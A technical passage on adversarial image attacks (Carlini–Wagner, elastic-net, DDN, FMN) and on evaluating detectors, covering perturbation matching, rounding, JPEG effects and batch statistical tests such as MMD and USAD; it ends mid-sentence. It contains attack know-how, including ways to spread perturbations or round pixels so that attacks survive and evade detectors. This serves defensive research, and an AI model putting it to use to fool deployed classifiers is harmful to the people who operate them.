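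The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target must lead every other class before the error term stops falling. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for their main attacks. On the example classifier, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation for a given κ has a norm of (50 + κ)/54.7, so raising κ from 0 to 50 doubles the norm to 1.83.

The effect of a given κ depends on the number of classes and the scale of the network's scores. κ = 5 guarantees the wrong label a probability of at least 99.3% with two classes, but only 13% with 1,000, because the other 999 can share the rest. Carlini and Wagner measured an average ℓ1 norm of 5.8 for the scores of one network and 482 for a version trained by defensive distillation, a method meant to resist attacks. A κ of 20 would therefore be demanding on the first network but almost negligible on the distilled one.

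The ℓ∞ version needs a different size term because the ℓ∞ norm penalises only the largest change, so gradient descent lowers one value while another rises. The attack penalises every change above a threshold τ, multiplies τ by 0.9 each time all changes fall below it, and stops when they no longer do. The ℓ0 version runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributed least.

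Carlini and Wagner tested all three on 1,000 ImageNet images with Inception v3. Every attack succeeded, with these average sizes:

| Target class | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm | Pixels changed by the ℓ0 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0.32 | 0.004 | 48 |
| Random | 0.96 | 0.006 | 410 |
| Hardest | 2.22 | 0.01 | 5,200 |

For the easiest target, DeepFool's average ℓ2 norm was 0.91, almost three times the new attack's. Even FGSM matched the new attack's ℓ∞ norm of 0.004 when its ε was tuned for each image, because a single brightness step was enough to fool the classifier.

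An ℓ2 norm of 0.32 is tiny for this network's 299×299 inputs. It corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.16 brightness steps per value, so rounding to whole steps restores at least nine-tenths of the values to their originals. FGSM changes nearly every value by at least one step. A Carlini–Wagner image with κ = 0 therefore contains much less pixel change to detect, although its closeness to the decision boundary may make it detectable.

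### The elastic-net attack

Chen, Sharma and colleagues published the elastic-net attack, or EAD, in 2018. It keeps Carlini and Wagner's error term, including κ, and adds an ℓ1 term to the size:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁, subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

Because of the ℓ1 term, the attack moves every change towards zero by a fixed amount after each gradient step and sets changes smaller than that amount to exactly zero. When β, the weight on the ℓ1 term, is 0, the objective is the same as in the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack.

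On the example classifier, the solution changes an input with weight wᵢ by max(c|wᵢ| − β, 0)/2, so an input changes only if c|wᵢ| exceeds β. With β = 0.01, reaching the boundary takes c ≈ 0.076. The weak inputs then have c|wᵢ| = 0.0076, which is below β, so they don't change. Each of the 1,505 strong inputs changes by 8.5 steps. Without the β penalty, all 150,528 inputs would change.

### Attacks that adjust the norm as they go

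The Carlini–Wagner attack is slow because it has to find a suitable constant c for each image. Later methods avoid this constant. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* divides them into boundary attacks and projected-gradient attacks.

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), one of the four components of AutoAttack, moves along the decision boundary towards the point closest to the original image. It needs few steps, but each one requires solving an optimisation problem that takes a fair amount of computation.

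The decoupling direction and norm attack (DDN) takes projected-gradient steps, as PGD does, but changes the budget ε at each step. DDN lowers ε if the current image fools the classifier and raises it otherwise. It then takes a gradient step to increase the error and rescales the perturbation to norm ε. The gradient therefore determines only the perturbation's direction, and the rule for ε determines its size. DDN works only in ℓ2 and needs a starting value for ε.

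The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends this idea to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Each iteration has two parts:

1. **Adjust ε.** Until the attack has found an adversarial image, it sets ε to the current norm plus the estimated distance to the boundary, using the same linear formula as DeepFool. After that, it multiplies ε by 1 − γ when the current image is adversarial and by 1 + γ when it is not.
2. **Adjust the perturbation.** The attack takes a step along the normalised gradient of the margin, projects the result into the ε limit and clips the pixels to their valid range.

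FMN keeps the smallest successful perturbation so far. If γ is 5%, success at ε = 1 lowers the limit to 0.95, and failure at 0.95 then raises it to just under 1. Both γ and the step size shrink, so the image crosses back and forth over the boundary in smaller and smaller movements. On the example classifier, the first ℓ2 estimate is already exact, at 0.91.

Unlike DDN, FMN lets the perturbation be smaller than the limit, because forcing it to equal the limit would hinder the search in norms that favour few changes. In its developers' tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, FMN clearly beat earlier minimum-norm attacks in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and roughly matched them in ℓ2.

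*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) makes the FMN attack's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule interchangeable, and automatically searches for the settings that give the smallest median perturbation for each classifier. Its ℓ∞ version steps along the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does, whereas the original FMN scales the gradient by its ℓ2 norm. Two programs called "FMN" may therefore leave different patterns in the pixels.

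### Comparing attacks of both kinds

A bounded attack's success rate is hard to compare directly with an optimised attack's median norm, so AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, converts both into a curve of accuracy against perturbation size. It allows each attack a combined 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image and keeps the best image the attack found. For each bounded attack, it searches for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds.

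The benchmark then combines the attacks, taking for each image the smallest successful perturbation any of them found. This gives a reference curve that reaches zero accuracy at some size ε₀. An attack's optimality score is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the accuracy on clean images, A the area under the attack's curve and A* the area under the reference curve. If ρε₀ is 8, A is 4 and A* is 3, the score is 4/5, or 80%. An attack scores 100% if it matches the best known perturbation on every image.

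These are average scores for some of the highest- and lowest-ranked attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, with dashes where the version shown was in neither group or does not support the norm:

| Attack | Kind | ℓ2 score | ℓ∞ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | Optimised | 92.9% | – |
| APGD | Bounded, with a search over ε | 92.9% | 97.5% |
| Targeted APGD | Bounded, with a search over ε | 92.2% | 97.6% |
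| FMN | Optimised | 90.8% | – |
| BIM (Foolbox library) | Bounded, with a search over ε | – | 94.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Optimised | – | 62.5% |
| DeepFool (Foolbox library) | Optimised | 40.6% | 46.8% |

On ImageNet, DDN ranked first in ℓ2, and targeted APGD ranked first in ℓ∞ with 99.2%. BIM, one of the oldest iterative attacks, scored 98% in ℓ∞. The elastic-net attack came fifth in ℓ1 with 90.7% and took less than a quarter of the time most of its competitors needed.

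The ℓ∞ Carlini–Wagner attack ranks low partly because of the 2,000-pass limit. Common implementations use around 10,000 steps by default, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten the search. The benchmark uses mostly defended networks (four of the five on CIFAR-10 and three of the four on ImageNet), so the ranking may differ on undefended ones.

Nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient or use only its sign, so the step size does not depend on the gradient's size. None of the first-placed attacks uses a fixed step size.

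Different implementations of the same attack often gave very different results. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, while the ART library's version scored about 26%. ART starts from five random points by default, while the original starts from one, so ART used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, the AdvLib library's APGD scored 97% and the original code 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues attribute this gap to the loss, which is DLR by default in AdvLib and was cross-entropy in the original. They also found programming errors that made some attacks crash, including one in a DeepFool implementation.

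These differences also affect detection tests, because a poor implementation of an optimised attack can return perturbations several times larger than necessary, which are probably easier to detect. A detection rate against "DeepFool" or "CW" therefore means little without the library, version and settings, or at least the resulting norms.

### Do ℓ1 attacks need large changes?

The ℓ1 solution for the example classifier can change either 50 values across their whole range or 1,505 values by 8.5 steps each, with the same ℓ1 norm. Real ℓ1 attacks tend to concentrate their changes on few values. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested whether this concentration is necessary. They fixed the ℓ1 budget at 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, and capped the change to any single value at levels from 64/255 down to 2/255.

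They ran APGD, FMN and SLIDE, another ℓ1 attack, on six combinations of dataset and undefended network. In all 18 cases, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate with a cap of 32/255 or tighter. For APGD on an ImageNet ResNet-50, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate only from 89% to 85%.

Shirian and colleagues checked whether capped perturbations look less concentrated only because they use less of the budget. They reran the uncapped attack on each image with the ℓ1 norm that the capped attack had used. On ResNet-50, the median largest change was still 117 brightness steps without the cap, compared with 4 with it. They measured spread as ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which equals k when k values change by the same amount. The median spread was 215 without the cap and 1,770 with it.

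The attack has to keep the perturbation within the cap during the search. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, APGD succeeded on 92% of images when it did this, but on only 47% when its finished perturbations were clipped instead. For FMN the figures were 92% and 4%. FMN's success rate probably fell further because FMN stops at the decision boundary, so removing almost any part of the perturbation restores the correct label, whereas APGD goes past the boundary and can lose some of the perturbation and still succeed.

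The retention figures may be slightly too high, because the uncapped attacks were not at full strength. On a vision transformer, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. A perfect attack would succeed at least as often without a cap, since every capped perturbation is also allowed without one. On ResNet-50, running APGD five times instead of once narrowed a similar gap from 4 to 2 percentage points.

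Results were less consistent on networks trained to resist attacks. On two networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, APGD's success fell below 95% of its original level at every cap tested.

The study did not test detectors, but its results suggest that attackers could evade those that look for a few isolated, extreme pixel values. On an undefended network, an attacker can usually make many small changes instead.

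### Where the two kinds meet

A Carlini–Wagner attack with a high κ behaves much like a bounded attack. It still minimises the norm, but the goal is now a point well inside the wrong class. On the example classifier the two can coincide exactly:

| ℓ2 attack | Norm | Final margin |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 50 | 1.83 | −50 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 283 | 6.1 | −283 |
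| PGD, ε = 6.1 | 6.1 | −283 |

The last two are the same image, so no detector could tell them apart. Results over a whole dataset would still differ, because a fixed κ gives every image the same final margin and lets the norm vary, while a fixed ε does the reverse.

Attackers can also use the Carlini–Wagner error term as the loss in PGD, with a fixed ε, which makes the attack norm-bounded. It has no size term and no search over c, so it can continue past the decision boundary unless the program stops at the first success. If a results table gives a single ε for "CW", it may well describe this attack.

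The reverse mixture applies a budget to the results of an optimised attack. Mura and colleagues do this with FMN, and Shirian and colleagues do something similar when they report its success at a fixed ℓ1 budget. The cut-off changes only which images count as successes. Suppose the smallest perturbations of four images have norms of 0.5, 0.9, 2 and 4. With a cut-off at 3, the attack succeeds on the first three, whose perturbations have an average norm of about 1.1. PGD with ε = 3 could fool the classifier on the same three images, but it would usually give each a perturbation of norm 3. The two attacks would have the same success rate at the same stated budget, but the perturbations a detector has to find would be almost three times as large on average with PGD.

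## Preparing the two sets of images for a fair comparison

If a detector flags more bounded images than optimised ones, the cause may be the size of the perturbations, the way the tester saved the files or the choice of photographs. The tester has to control all three before attributing the difference to the kind of attack.

### Matching size, success or confidence

On the example classifier, an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 12.2, about 13 times that of the smallest ℓ2 perturbation (0.91). Comparing attacks at their default settings makes sense if the tester expects attackers to use them, but it can't separate the effect of the kind of attack from the effect of the perturbation's size.

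A fairer test holds one property equal. Take a bounded image made with a sign step of 4/255, which has an ℓ2 norm of 6.1 and a margin of −207. To find a Carlini–Wagner image to compare with it, the tester can adjust κ, which sets how far past the decision boundary the image must lie. The right κ depends on the property to be matched:

| Property held equal | κ | ℓ2 norm of the Carlini–Wagner image | Its final margin |
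|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Final margin | 207 | 4.7 | −207 |
| ℓ2 norm | 283 | 6.1 | −283 |

A tester who matches the two sets by success rate is comparing two attackers who only want a wrong label. The perturbations can still differ in size, and that difference alone may explain any gap in detection. On an undefended network, matching success rates may not even determine ε, because budgets of 2/255 and 16/255 can both fool the classifier on nearly every image. The tester can then use the smallest ε that reaches a chosen success rate, such as 90%.

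Matching the two sets by final margin, or by confidence in the wrong class, suits detectors that use the classifier's scores. Such detectors may respond to how close an image lies to the classifier's decision boundary, whatever the size of the perturbation.

Matching the two sets by ℓ2 norm removes the difference in perturbation size, but the perturbations still differ in pattern and in how far they go past the decision boundary. Matching also doesn't make them equally visible to people. Automated quality measures can't reliably show whether they are, since Fazlija and colleagues point out that these measures predict human perception poorly.

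Two sets of images can have the same average norm and still be poorly matched. Suppose two optimised images have norms of 1 and 11, and two bounded images both have a norm of 6, so the average is 6 in each set. A detector that flags every norm above 5 catches one of the optimised images and both bounded ones. Matching image by image avoids this problem, but the software may not allow it. Of the six attack libraries that Cinà and colleagues tested, only AdvLib accepts a separate ε for each image.

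The tester's choice of which attack to adjust also matters. If the tester runs a bounded attack at the smallest ε that works for each image, it becomes an optimised attack. Setting a high κ in an optimised attack makes it behave much like a bounded one.

The most informative design is to run the bounded attack at several values of ε and the optimised attack at several values of κ, then plot each attack's detection rate against the ℓ2 norm. If the curves coincide, perturbation size explains the difference in detection between the default settings. If one curve stays above the other, the pattern or the overshoot also affects detection. Reporting the success rate and median margin at each point lets readers match the attacks on those measures too.

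An experiment on ImageNet shows why the details of matching matter. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, attacked EfficientNet-b0, an undefended classifier, and tested the images with SRNet, a network built to find hidden messages in pictures. At a false-positive rate of 5%, they measured:

| Attack | Success rate | Average ℓ2 norm | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
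| FGSM | 89.7% | 1.12 | 93.5% |
| PGD (ℓ2) | 88.0% | 0.33 | 93.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 89.7% | 0.38 | 94.5% |
| DDN | 83.2% | 0.73 | 94.8% |

Detection rates were nearly the same for perturbations whose norms differed by more than a factor of three. However, Bonnet and colleagues increased the size of the FGSM and PGD perturbations only until the label changed, so they used both bounded attacks as optimised ones. Even the FGSM norm is less than a tenth of the norm of a full 8/255 perturbation, which is 12.2. The experiment therefore compares four ways of finding small perturbations and does not show how detection differs at ordinary fixed budgets.

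### Rounding to whole brightness steps

Attack programs compute with fractions, but an 8-bit image file stores only whole brightness steps. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) uses "discretization error" for the largest change that the conversion causes. On the example classifier, rounding to the nearest step has very different effects on the three minimal perturbations:

| Perturbation | Steps on strong and weak inputs | After rounding | ℓ2 norm after rounding | Margin after rounding |
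|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ℓ2 | 4.26 and 0.43 | 4 and 0 | 0.61 | 26 |
| Smallest ℓ∞ | 0.78 and 0.78 | 1 and 1 | 1.52 | −14 |
| Smallest ℓ1, spread evenly | 8.47 and 0 | 8 and 0 | 1.22 | 2.8 |

Rounding removes the half of the ℓ2 perturbation's effect that comes from the weak inputs. This leaves the margin at about 26, so the attack fails. Rounding makes the ℓ∞ perturbation larger, and that attack easily succeeds.

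The conversion method matters too. *DMS* (2024) lists rounding up, rounding to the nearest number and truncating, which drops the decimal part. With truncation, a pixel value of 120 that rises by 0.78 goes back to 120, while one that falls by 0.78 becomes 119. If half the weights of each size are positive, truncating the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation keeps only half the effect it has when rounded to the nearest number. The margin is then about 18 and the attack fails. Truncation also darkens the picture by half a step on average, which a detector could learn to recognise.

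In *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) looked at 25 papers on attacks from recent computer-vision conferences and found that 88% of them produced images with unrounded pixel values. They argue that this misrepresents the threat, because even an attacker who knows everything about a classifier and can experiment on a private copy must still submit an ordinary image file to the real one.

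They also worked out how rounding changes the size of a perturbation. If the perturbation's direction is random, rounding tends to shrink it when the root-mean-square change is below about 0.28 steps and to enlarge it above that. For FGSM, rounding cancels the whole perturbation if ε is below half a step and raises every change to a full step if ε is between half a step and one step.

The paper's experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images. Against ResNet-18, rounding to the nearest step ruined FGSM, BIM, ℓ2 PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks at the small sizes those attacks had found. Large perturbations can fail too. The paper shows four photographs attacked with ℓ2 PGD on a network trained to resist attacks, with root-mean-square changes of 7 to 12 steps. Rounding restored the correct label on three. An image that ends just past the decision boundary can return to the correct side after a small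 random change, however far it has moved from the original.

An attacker can avoid much of this loss by choosing whether to round each value up or down. Bonnet and colleagues use the gradient to rank the values by how much each choice helps the attack relative to the size it adds to the perturbation, then search for the smallest perturbation that still fools the classifier. On ImageNet, the search took at most 18 extra forward passes. On the example classifier, the method moves every strong input by 5 steps and about 52,250 of the weak inputs by one step, leaving the other 96,800 or so unchanged. This brings the margin to zero with an ℓ2 norm of 1.18, compared with 0.91 before rounding.

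With this method, the success rates at each size were close to those of the unrounded attacks, and the differences between attacks became tiny. Some of the size advantage reported for the best optimised attacks may therefore disappear in real files. Carlini and Wagner had already counted only attacks that still succeeded after rounding. If rounding weakened an attack, they could repair it by changing one pixel value at a time. They note that rounding rarely affects FGSM at ε = 0.1, or about 25 steps, so it weakens small optimised perturbations more than large bounded ones.

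Unrounded images can also make detection look far too easy. If clean images have whole-number pixel values and attacked ones have fractional values, checking for fractions separates them perfectly. Bonnet and colleagues remark that such a check would be the simplest defence and would block most published attacks. In *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, they could not reproduce another team's good results with an older detector, and they suggest that rounding or more refined attacks explain the difference.

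A tester should therefore round the images, run the classifier again and then measure the norms. Rounding also limits how closely perturbations can be matched in size. Changing every value of a 224×224 image by at least one step gives an ℓ2 norm of at least 1.52, so a dense sign pattern can match a Carlini–Wagner perturbation of norm 0.38 only if most of its changes become zero.

### JPEG compression and resizing

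JPEG compression changes the image more than rounding does. Georgia Tech's *Defending AI with JPEG Compression* explains that JPEG separates brightness from colour, stores the colour at lower resolution and converts blocks of the image into frequencies. JPEG then rounds the strength of each frequency, most coarsely for fine detail.

If each brightness value in an 8×8 JPEG block moves up or down by one step at random, each of the block's 64 frequency strengths changes by about 1. At a common quality setting of 75, JPEG rounds the brightness frequency strengths to multiples of between 5 and about 60, so most of these changes disappear, but a few push a strength over a rounding threshold and become much larger. An 8/255 perturbation changes the strengths by about 8, so more of it remains after rounding. JPEG therefore tends to remove small optimised perturbations more readily than 8/255 ones.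 If only a few optimised images still fool the classifier after compression, they are an unrepresentative sample.

An attacker who prepares for JPEG compression can make adversarial images that survive it. Shin and Song (2017) did this by including an approximation of JPEG in the network they attacked. In *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas extended their own work on rounding to cover JPEG's frequencies. Defenders can also compress images on purpose, and *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (2018) tested this on ImageNet, along with reducing the number of brightness levels. A tester who compresses images for the comparison should say whether the compression belongs to the attack, the file format or the defence.

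Resizing can also weaken a perturbation. Averaging each 2×2 block of pixels, which halves an image's width and height, also halves the root-mean-square size of a perturbation with random signs and cancels one with alternating signs. Bonnet and colleagues point out that a classifier resizes an image after the attacker submits it. The attacker therefore has to perturb the full-size image, while most experiments perturb the network's resized input.

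Resizing can also happen by accident. A common ImageNet loading routine resizes each image so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crops it to the central 224×224. If the tester saves a 224×224 adversarial image and loads it with the same routine, the routine enlarges the image and cuts off almost a quarter of its area. The network then receives a different perturbation from the one the attack computed.

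### Selecting the images

Images that the classifier already gets wrong should be removed before the attack. The smallest perturbation that causes an error on such an image is zero, so an optimised attack may return the image unchanged and count it as a success, while a bounded attack may perturb it anyway.

Suppose the classifier is right on 80% of the photographs, and a detector flags every perturbed image and 5% of clean ones. If the tester keeps all the photographs, the detector flags 100% of the bounded set but only 81% of the optimised set, because the 20% that the classifier got wrong are still clean in the optimised set. The gap comes entirely from including those misclassified photographs. Bonnet and colleagues avoided this by attacking only images that the classifier labelled correctly.

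The tester should treat failed attacks the same way in both sets, because some programs return the clean image after a failure and others return a perturbed one. The simplest rule is to keep only the photographs on which both attacks succeed. This makes the comparison fair but removes the photographs that are hardest to attack, so the tester should report how many were removed and why.

Another option is to count every attempt and report the share that both fools the classifier and escapes the detector. In Bonnet and colleagues' results, ℓ2 PGD fooled the classifier in 88.0% of attempts and the detector missed 6.7% of those successes, so 5.9% of all attempts fooled both. On this measure, an attack that rarely works can't look strong just because its few successes are hard to detect.

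For a single-image detector, the clean and adversarial classes should come from the same source photographs. Otherwise the detector may learn differences in subject or camera. A batch test assumes that its two groups are independent samples, so the tester should draw different photographs for each group at random from the same pool.

Both classes also need the same processing. ImageNet's photographs are JPEG files, and a typical attack program decodes them, resizes and crops them, perturbs the result and saves it in a lossless format. If the clean class consists of the original files, a detector can separate the classes by image size or traces of compression. The clean images should therefore go through every step except the perturbation. A third set, made by adding random noise to clean images with the same norm as the adversarial perturbations, is a useful control. If the detector flags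 these images as often as the adversarial ones, it is probably detecting noise in general.

### Similar perturbations with different detection rates

If similar perturbations were equally detectable, testers could save a lot of work by using one attack to represent a whole group. In *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli looked for such groups. They ran 12 attacks with many settings on the first 100 images of CIFAR-10, producing 22,200 adversarial images for each of two classifiers. They then measured each perturbation with four norms and eight measures of image quality.

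They tested two detectors, each with a false-positive rate of about 2%. MagNet reconstructs an image with a network trained on clean pictures and flags large reconstruction errors. Feature squeezing simplifies the image and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. The detection rates for six of the attacks varied widely within both kinds:

| Attack | Kind | Main setting | MagNet | Feature squeezing |
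|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Bounded | ε from 0.001 to 0.01 | 5.7% | 4.0% |
| BIM | Bounded | ε from 0.001 to 0.1 | 63.0% | 65.0% |
| PGD | Bounded | ε from 0.01 to 10 | 99% | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Optimised | κ from 1 to 50 | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Elastic-net | Optimised | κ from 0 to 50 | 10.0% | 2.3% |
| DeepFool | Optimised | Overshoot from 0 to 10 | 3.1% | 3.8% |

Much of the difference among the bounded attacks probably comes from their budgets. The largest PGD budget is 1,000 times the largest FGSM budget, and it exceeds the pixel range if values run from 0 to 1, as they appear to in the sample data. An average over such settings depends as much on the chosen range of budgets as on the attack.

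Puccetti and colleagues next trained a program to predict from the 12 measurements whether a detector would flag an image. They trained it on one attack and tested it on another, and scored it with a correlation that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. On the smaller classifier, FGSM, BIM and PGD fell into the same group based on these measurements. But a program trained on FGSM scored only 0.004 on BIM, and one trained on BIM scored 0.116 on FGSM. A program trained on the elastic-net attack scored 0.071 on Carlini–Wagner, although the two attacks share an error term.

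The exception was the pair Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. Both follow the decision boundary using only the classifier's labels, and they predicted each other with scores of 0.64 and 0.70. On the larger classifier, ResNet-50, FGSM and BIM also predicted each other fairly well (0.50 and 0.60), as did FGSM and DeepFool (0.47 and 0.62). The groups therefore depended on the classifier and did not match the division between bounded and optimised attacks.

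Puccetti and colleagues conclude that leaving out attacks risks invalidating an evaluation. Their evidence is limited to 100 very small source images, and they did not run Carlini–Wagner on ResNet-50 because it took too much computation. Some of the scores were low because the detectors flagged nearly every PGD image, so a predictor trained on PGD had almost no missed images to learn from. The results show that matching two sets on a norm or a quality score does not make them equally detectable, though they give no reason to ignore perturbation size.

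### Checklist before running a detector

1. Choose the property to match (ℓ2 norm, success rate or final margin) and state the question that the match answers.
2. Run several values of ε and κ, and report the spread of norms as well as the average.
3. Attack only photographs that the classifier labels correctly.
4. Save all images in the same format, reload them, and then measure success and norms again.
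5. Apply the same rule to failed attacks in both sets, and report how many images it removes.
6. Put the clean images through every processing step except the perturbation.
7. Add a control set with random noise of the same norm.
8. Include several attacks of each kind, with the library, version and settings for each.

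## Testing a batch of images against a clean reference set

A batch test can show that something is wrong with a group of images, such as the last 50 received, without identifying which ones are adversarial. That may be enough for the operator of a classifier to block the sender or switch to a slower and safer system. Batch tests also come with a guarantee on false alarms, which single-image detectors usually lack.

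### The permutation test

The defender keeps a reference set X of n clean images and collects a batch Y of m new ones. The null hypothesis is that both groups come from the same distribution. The test then has five steps:

1. Compute a statistic T(X, Y) that tends to be larger when the two groups are less alike.
2. Pool all n + m images, shuffle them and split them into new groups of n and m.
3. Compute the statistic again for the new groups.
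4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are R shuffled values, and count how many of them are at least as large as the original value. Call this count b.
5. Compute p = (1 + b)/(1 + R), and raise the alarm if p is at most α.

Suppose 12 of the 999 values computed after shuffling are at least as large as the original value. Then p = 13/1000 = 0.013, so the test raises an alarm at α = 5% but not at α = 1%.

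The extra 1 in the formula counts the original split. If the batch is clean, the original split is no different from a random one, so its value is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. The chance that it ranks in the top 13 is 1.3%. This holds for any statistic and any batch size, so the false-positive rate never exceeds α as long as the images are independent. The choice of statistic affects the test's power.

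### Maximum mean discrepancy and energy distance

Most batch tests for adversarial images use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two images are. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖a − b‖²/h²), which equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth h sets how quickly it falls. The squared MMD is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

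where E stands for an average, x and x′ are two different clean images, and y and y′ are two different images from the batch. It is large when images resemble their own group more than the other group.

The energy distance uses ordinary distances instead of similarities, so it has no bandwidth to choose. Its square is

D² = 2E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖.

In a small example, each image is a single number. The clean images are 1 and 3, and the batch is 6 and 8. The distance within each group is 2 and the average distance between the groups is 5, so D² = 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. With h = 4, the similarity is 0.78 within each group and averages 0.26 between them, so MMD² = 0.78 + 0.78 − 0.52 = 1.04.

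A poorly chosen bandwidth can ruin the MMD test. With h = 0.1, every similarity in this example is practically zero, and the MMD is zero for the original split and every shuffled split. With h = 1,000, the MMD depends almost entirely on the difference between the two group means.

With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A test based on it can therefore detect any difference in principle, given enough images, but it may need far more than a defender has.

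### Why pixel comparisons fail on photographs

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, applied both measures to adversarial inputs. They argued that these inputs must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. This is convincing for a large set of images, because a classifier that errs on 1% of clean images will not err on every image in a large sample from the same distribution. The argument does not establish how large the sample must be, and it proves nothing about a single image, since classifiers also get some clean images wrong.

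In experiments on MNIST digits, features of Android apps and medical measurements, a batch of 50 adversarial inputs was often enough for a statistical test to distinguish it from clean data. The attacks included FGSM.

The result did not hold for optimised attacks or for photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment using targeted images from their own attack. The MMD test failed when they changed only the attack, and it failed again on CIFAR-10, even with all 10,000 test images. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Gao, Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on CIFAR-10 against six attacks, including FGSM, BIM and PGD. The test failed on those too, so optimised attacks were not the only problem.

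Photographs differ so much from one another that a perturbation barely changes the pixel distances between them. Suppose two CIFAR-10 photographs differ by a root-mean-square 0.25 per value, which gives an ℓ2 distance of about 13.9. Changing every value of one photograph by 8/255 adds a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.7. If the perturbation is unrelated to the difference between the photographs, the distance grows only to about 14.0. The same perturbation stands out much more in MNIST digits because their backgrounds are plain.

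### Comparing the classifier's features

An attack can succeed only by changing the values inside the classifier, so these values are a more promising place to look than the pixels. Saha, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Attack Agnostic Statistical Method for Adversarial Detection*, compared the probabilities that the classifier gives to each class. For every class, they kept about 100 clean images as a reference set and measured how far other images with that predicted label were from it. On CIFAR-10, the energy distance gave these AUCs:

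| Images tested together | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 83.1% | 91.9% | 94.5% |
| 20 | 87.4% | 92.9% | 95.4% |

This experiment is one of the few on batches that compare bounded attacks with a real optimised attack, and the optimised images were easier to detect. A likely reason is that the classifier splits its probability between two classes when an image is just past the decision boundary, and it does this for few of the images it classifies correctly.

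The comparison has weaknesses. The network was only 71.8% accurate, and Saha and colleagues discarded the clean images it misclassified. Many of those would probably also have had split probabilities, so the real false-positive rate would be higher. The FGSM and PGD figures are averages over five budgets from 0.01 to 0.3, most of them far above 8/255. AUC also rises surprisingly little as the batch grows from 1 image to 20, which suggests that the average includes some classes or budgets where the method hardly works.

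Gao and colleagues instead adapted the MMD test. Their method, SAMMD (semantic-aware MMD), applies the kernel to features from one of the classifier's last layers and chooses the kernel's settings to maximise an estimate of the test's power. Even without these features, optimising the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel on pixels made the test much better at detecting FGSM and Square Attack on CIFAR-10, with budgets from 6/255 to 20/255.

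SAMMD also handles images that are not independent. Making four adversarial images from each photograph raised a standard measure of dependence by up to 14% compared with clean images. An ordinary permutation test then rejected the null hypothesis too often when both groups came from the same adversarial source. SAMMD replaces the permutations with a wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the statistic by random numbers that are correlated with their neighbours. This imitates the extra variation of dependent data and brought the rate of false rejections back to normal.

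A clean batch with dependent images, such as several frames from one video, is the more troublesome case for a defender because a permutation test may wrongly flag it.

### USAD: comparing spread and response to noise

SAMMD still measures the distance between two averages in the kernel's feature space. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, found that clean and adversarial batches often had similar MMD values even though the adversarial features were clearly more spread out. Their method, uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection (USAD), combines two statistics that target other differences. Both use f(x), the features from the classifier's second-to-last layer.

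**Variance discrepancy (VD)** compares how widely the features spread within each group. The spread of a group X is

V(X) = E[k(f(x), f(x))] − E[k(f(x), f(x′))],

and VD = (V(X) − V(Y))². With a Gaussian kernel the first term is 1, so V is 1 minus the average similarity between different images. Because of the square, VD rises whether the batch is more spread out than the reference set or less.

Suppose the clean features are 4 and 6 and the batch features are 1 and 9, so both groups have a mean of 5. With h = 4, the similarity is 0.78 in the clean group and 0.02 in the batch. The spreads are therefore 0.22 and 0.98, so VD is 0.58, while MMD² is only 0.02. In the earlier example, with 1 and 3 against 6 and 8, the spreads are equal, so VD is 0, while MMD² is 1.04. The raw values of VD and MMD² are not directly comparable, because the permutation test compares each statistic only with its own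 shuffled values.

**Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD)** compares how the features react to noise. The test makes K = 200 copies of each image and adds Gaussian noise δ with a standard deviation of one brightness step to every copy. It then computes the covariance matrix of the copies' features:

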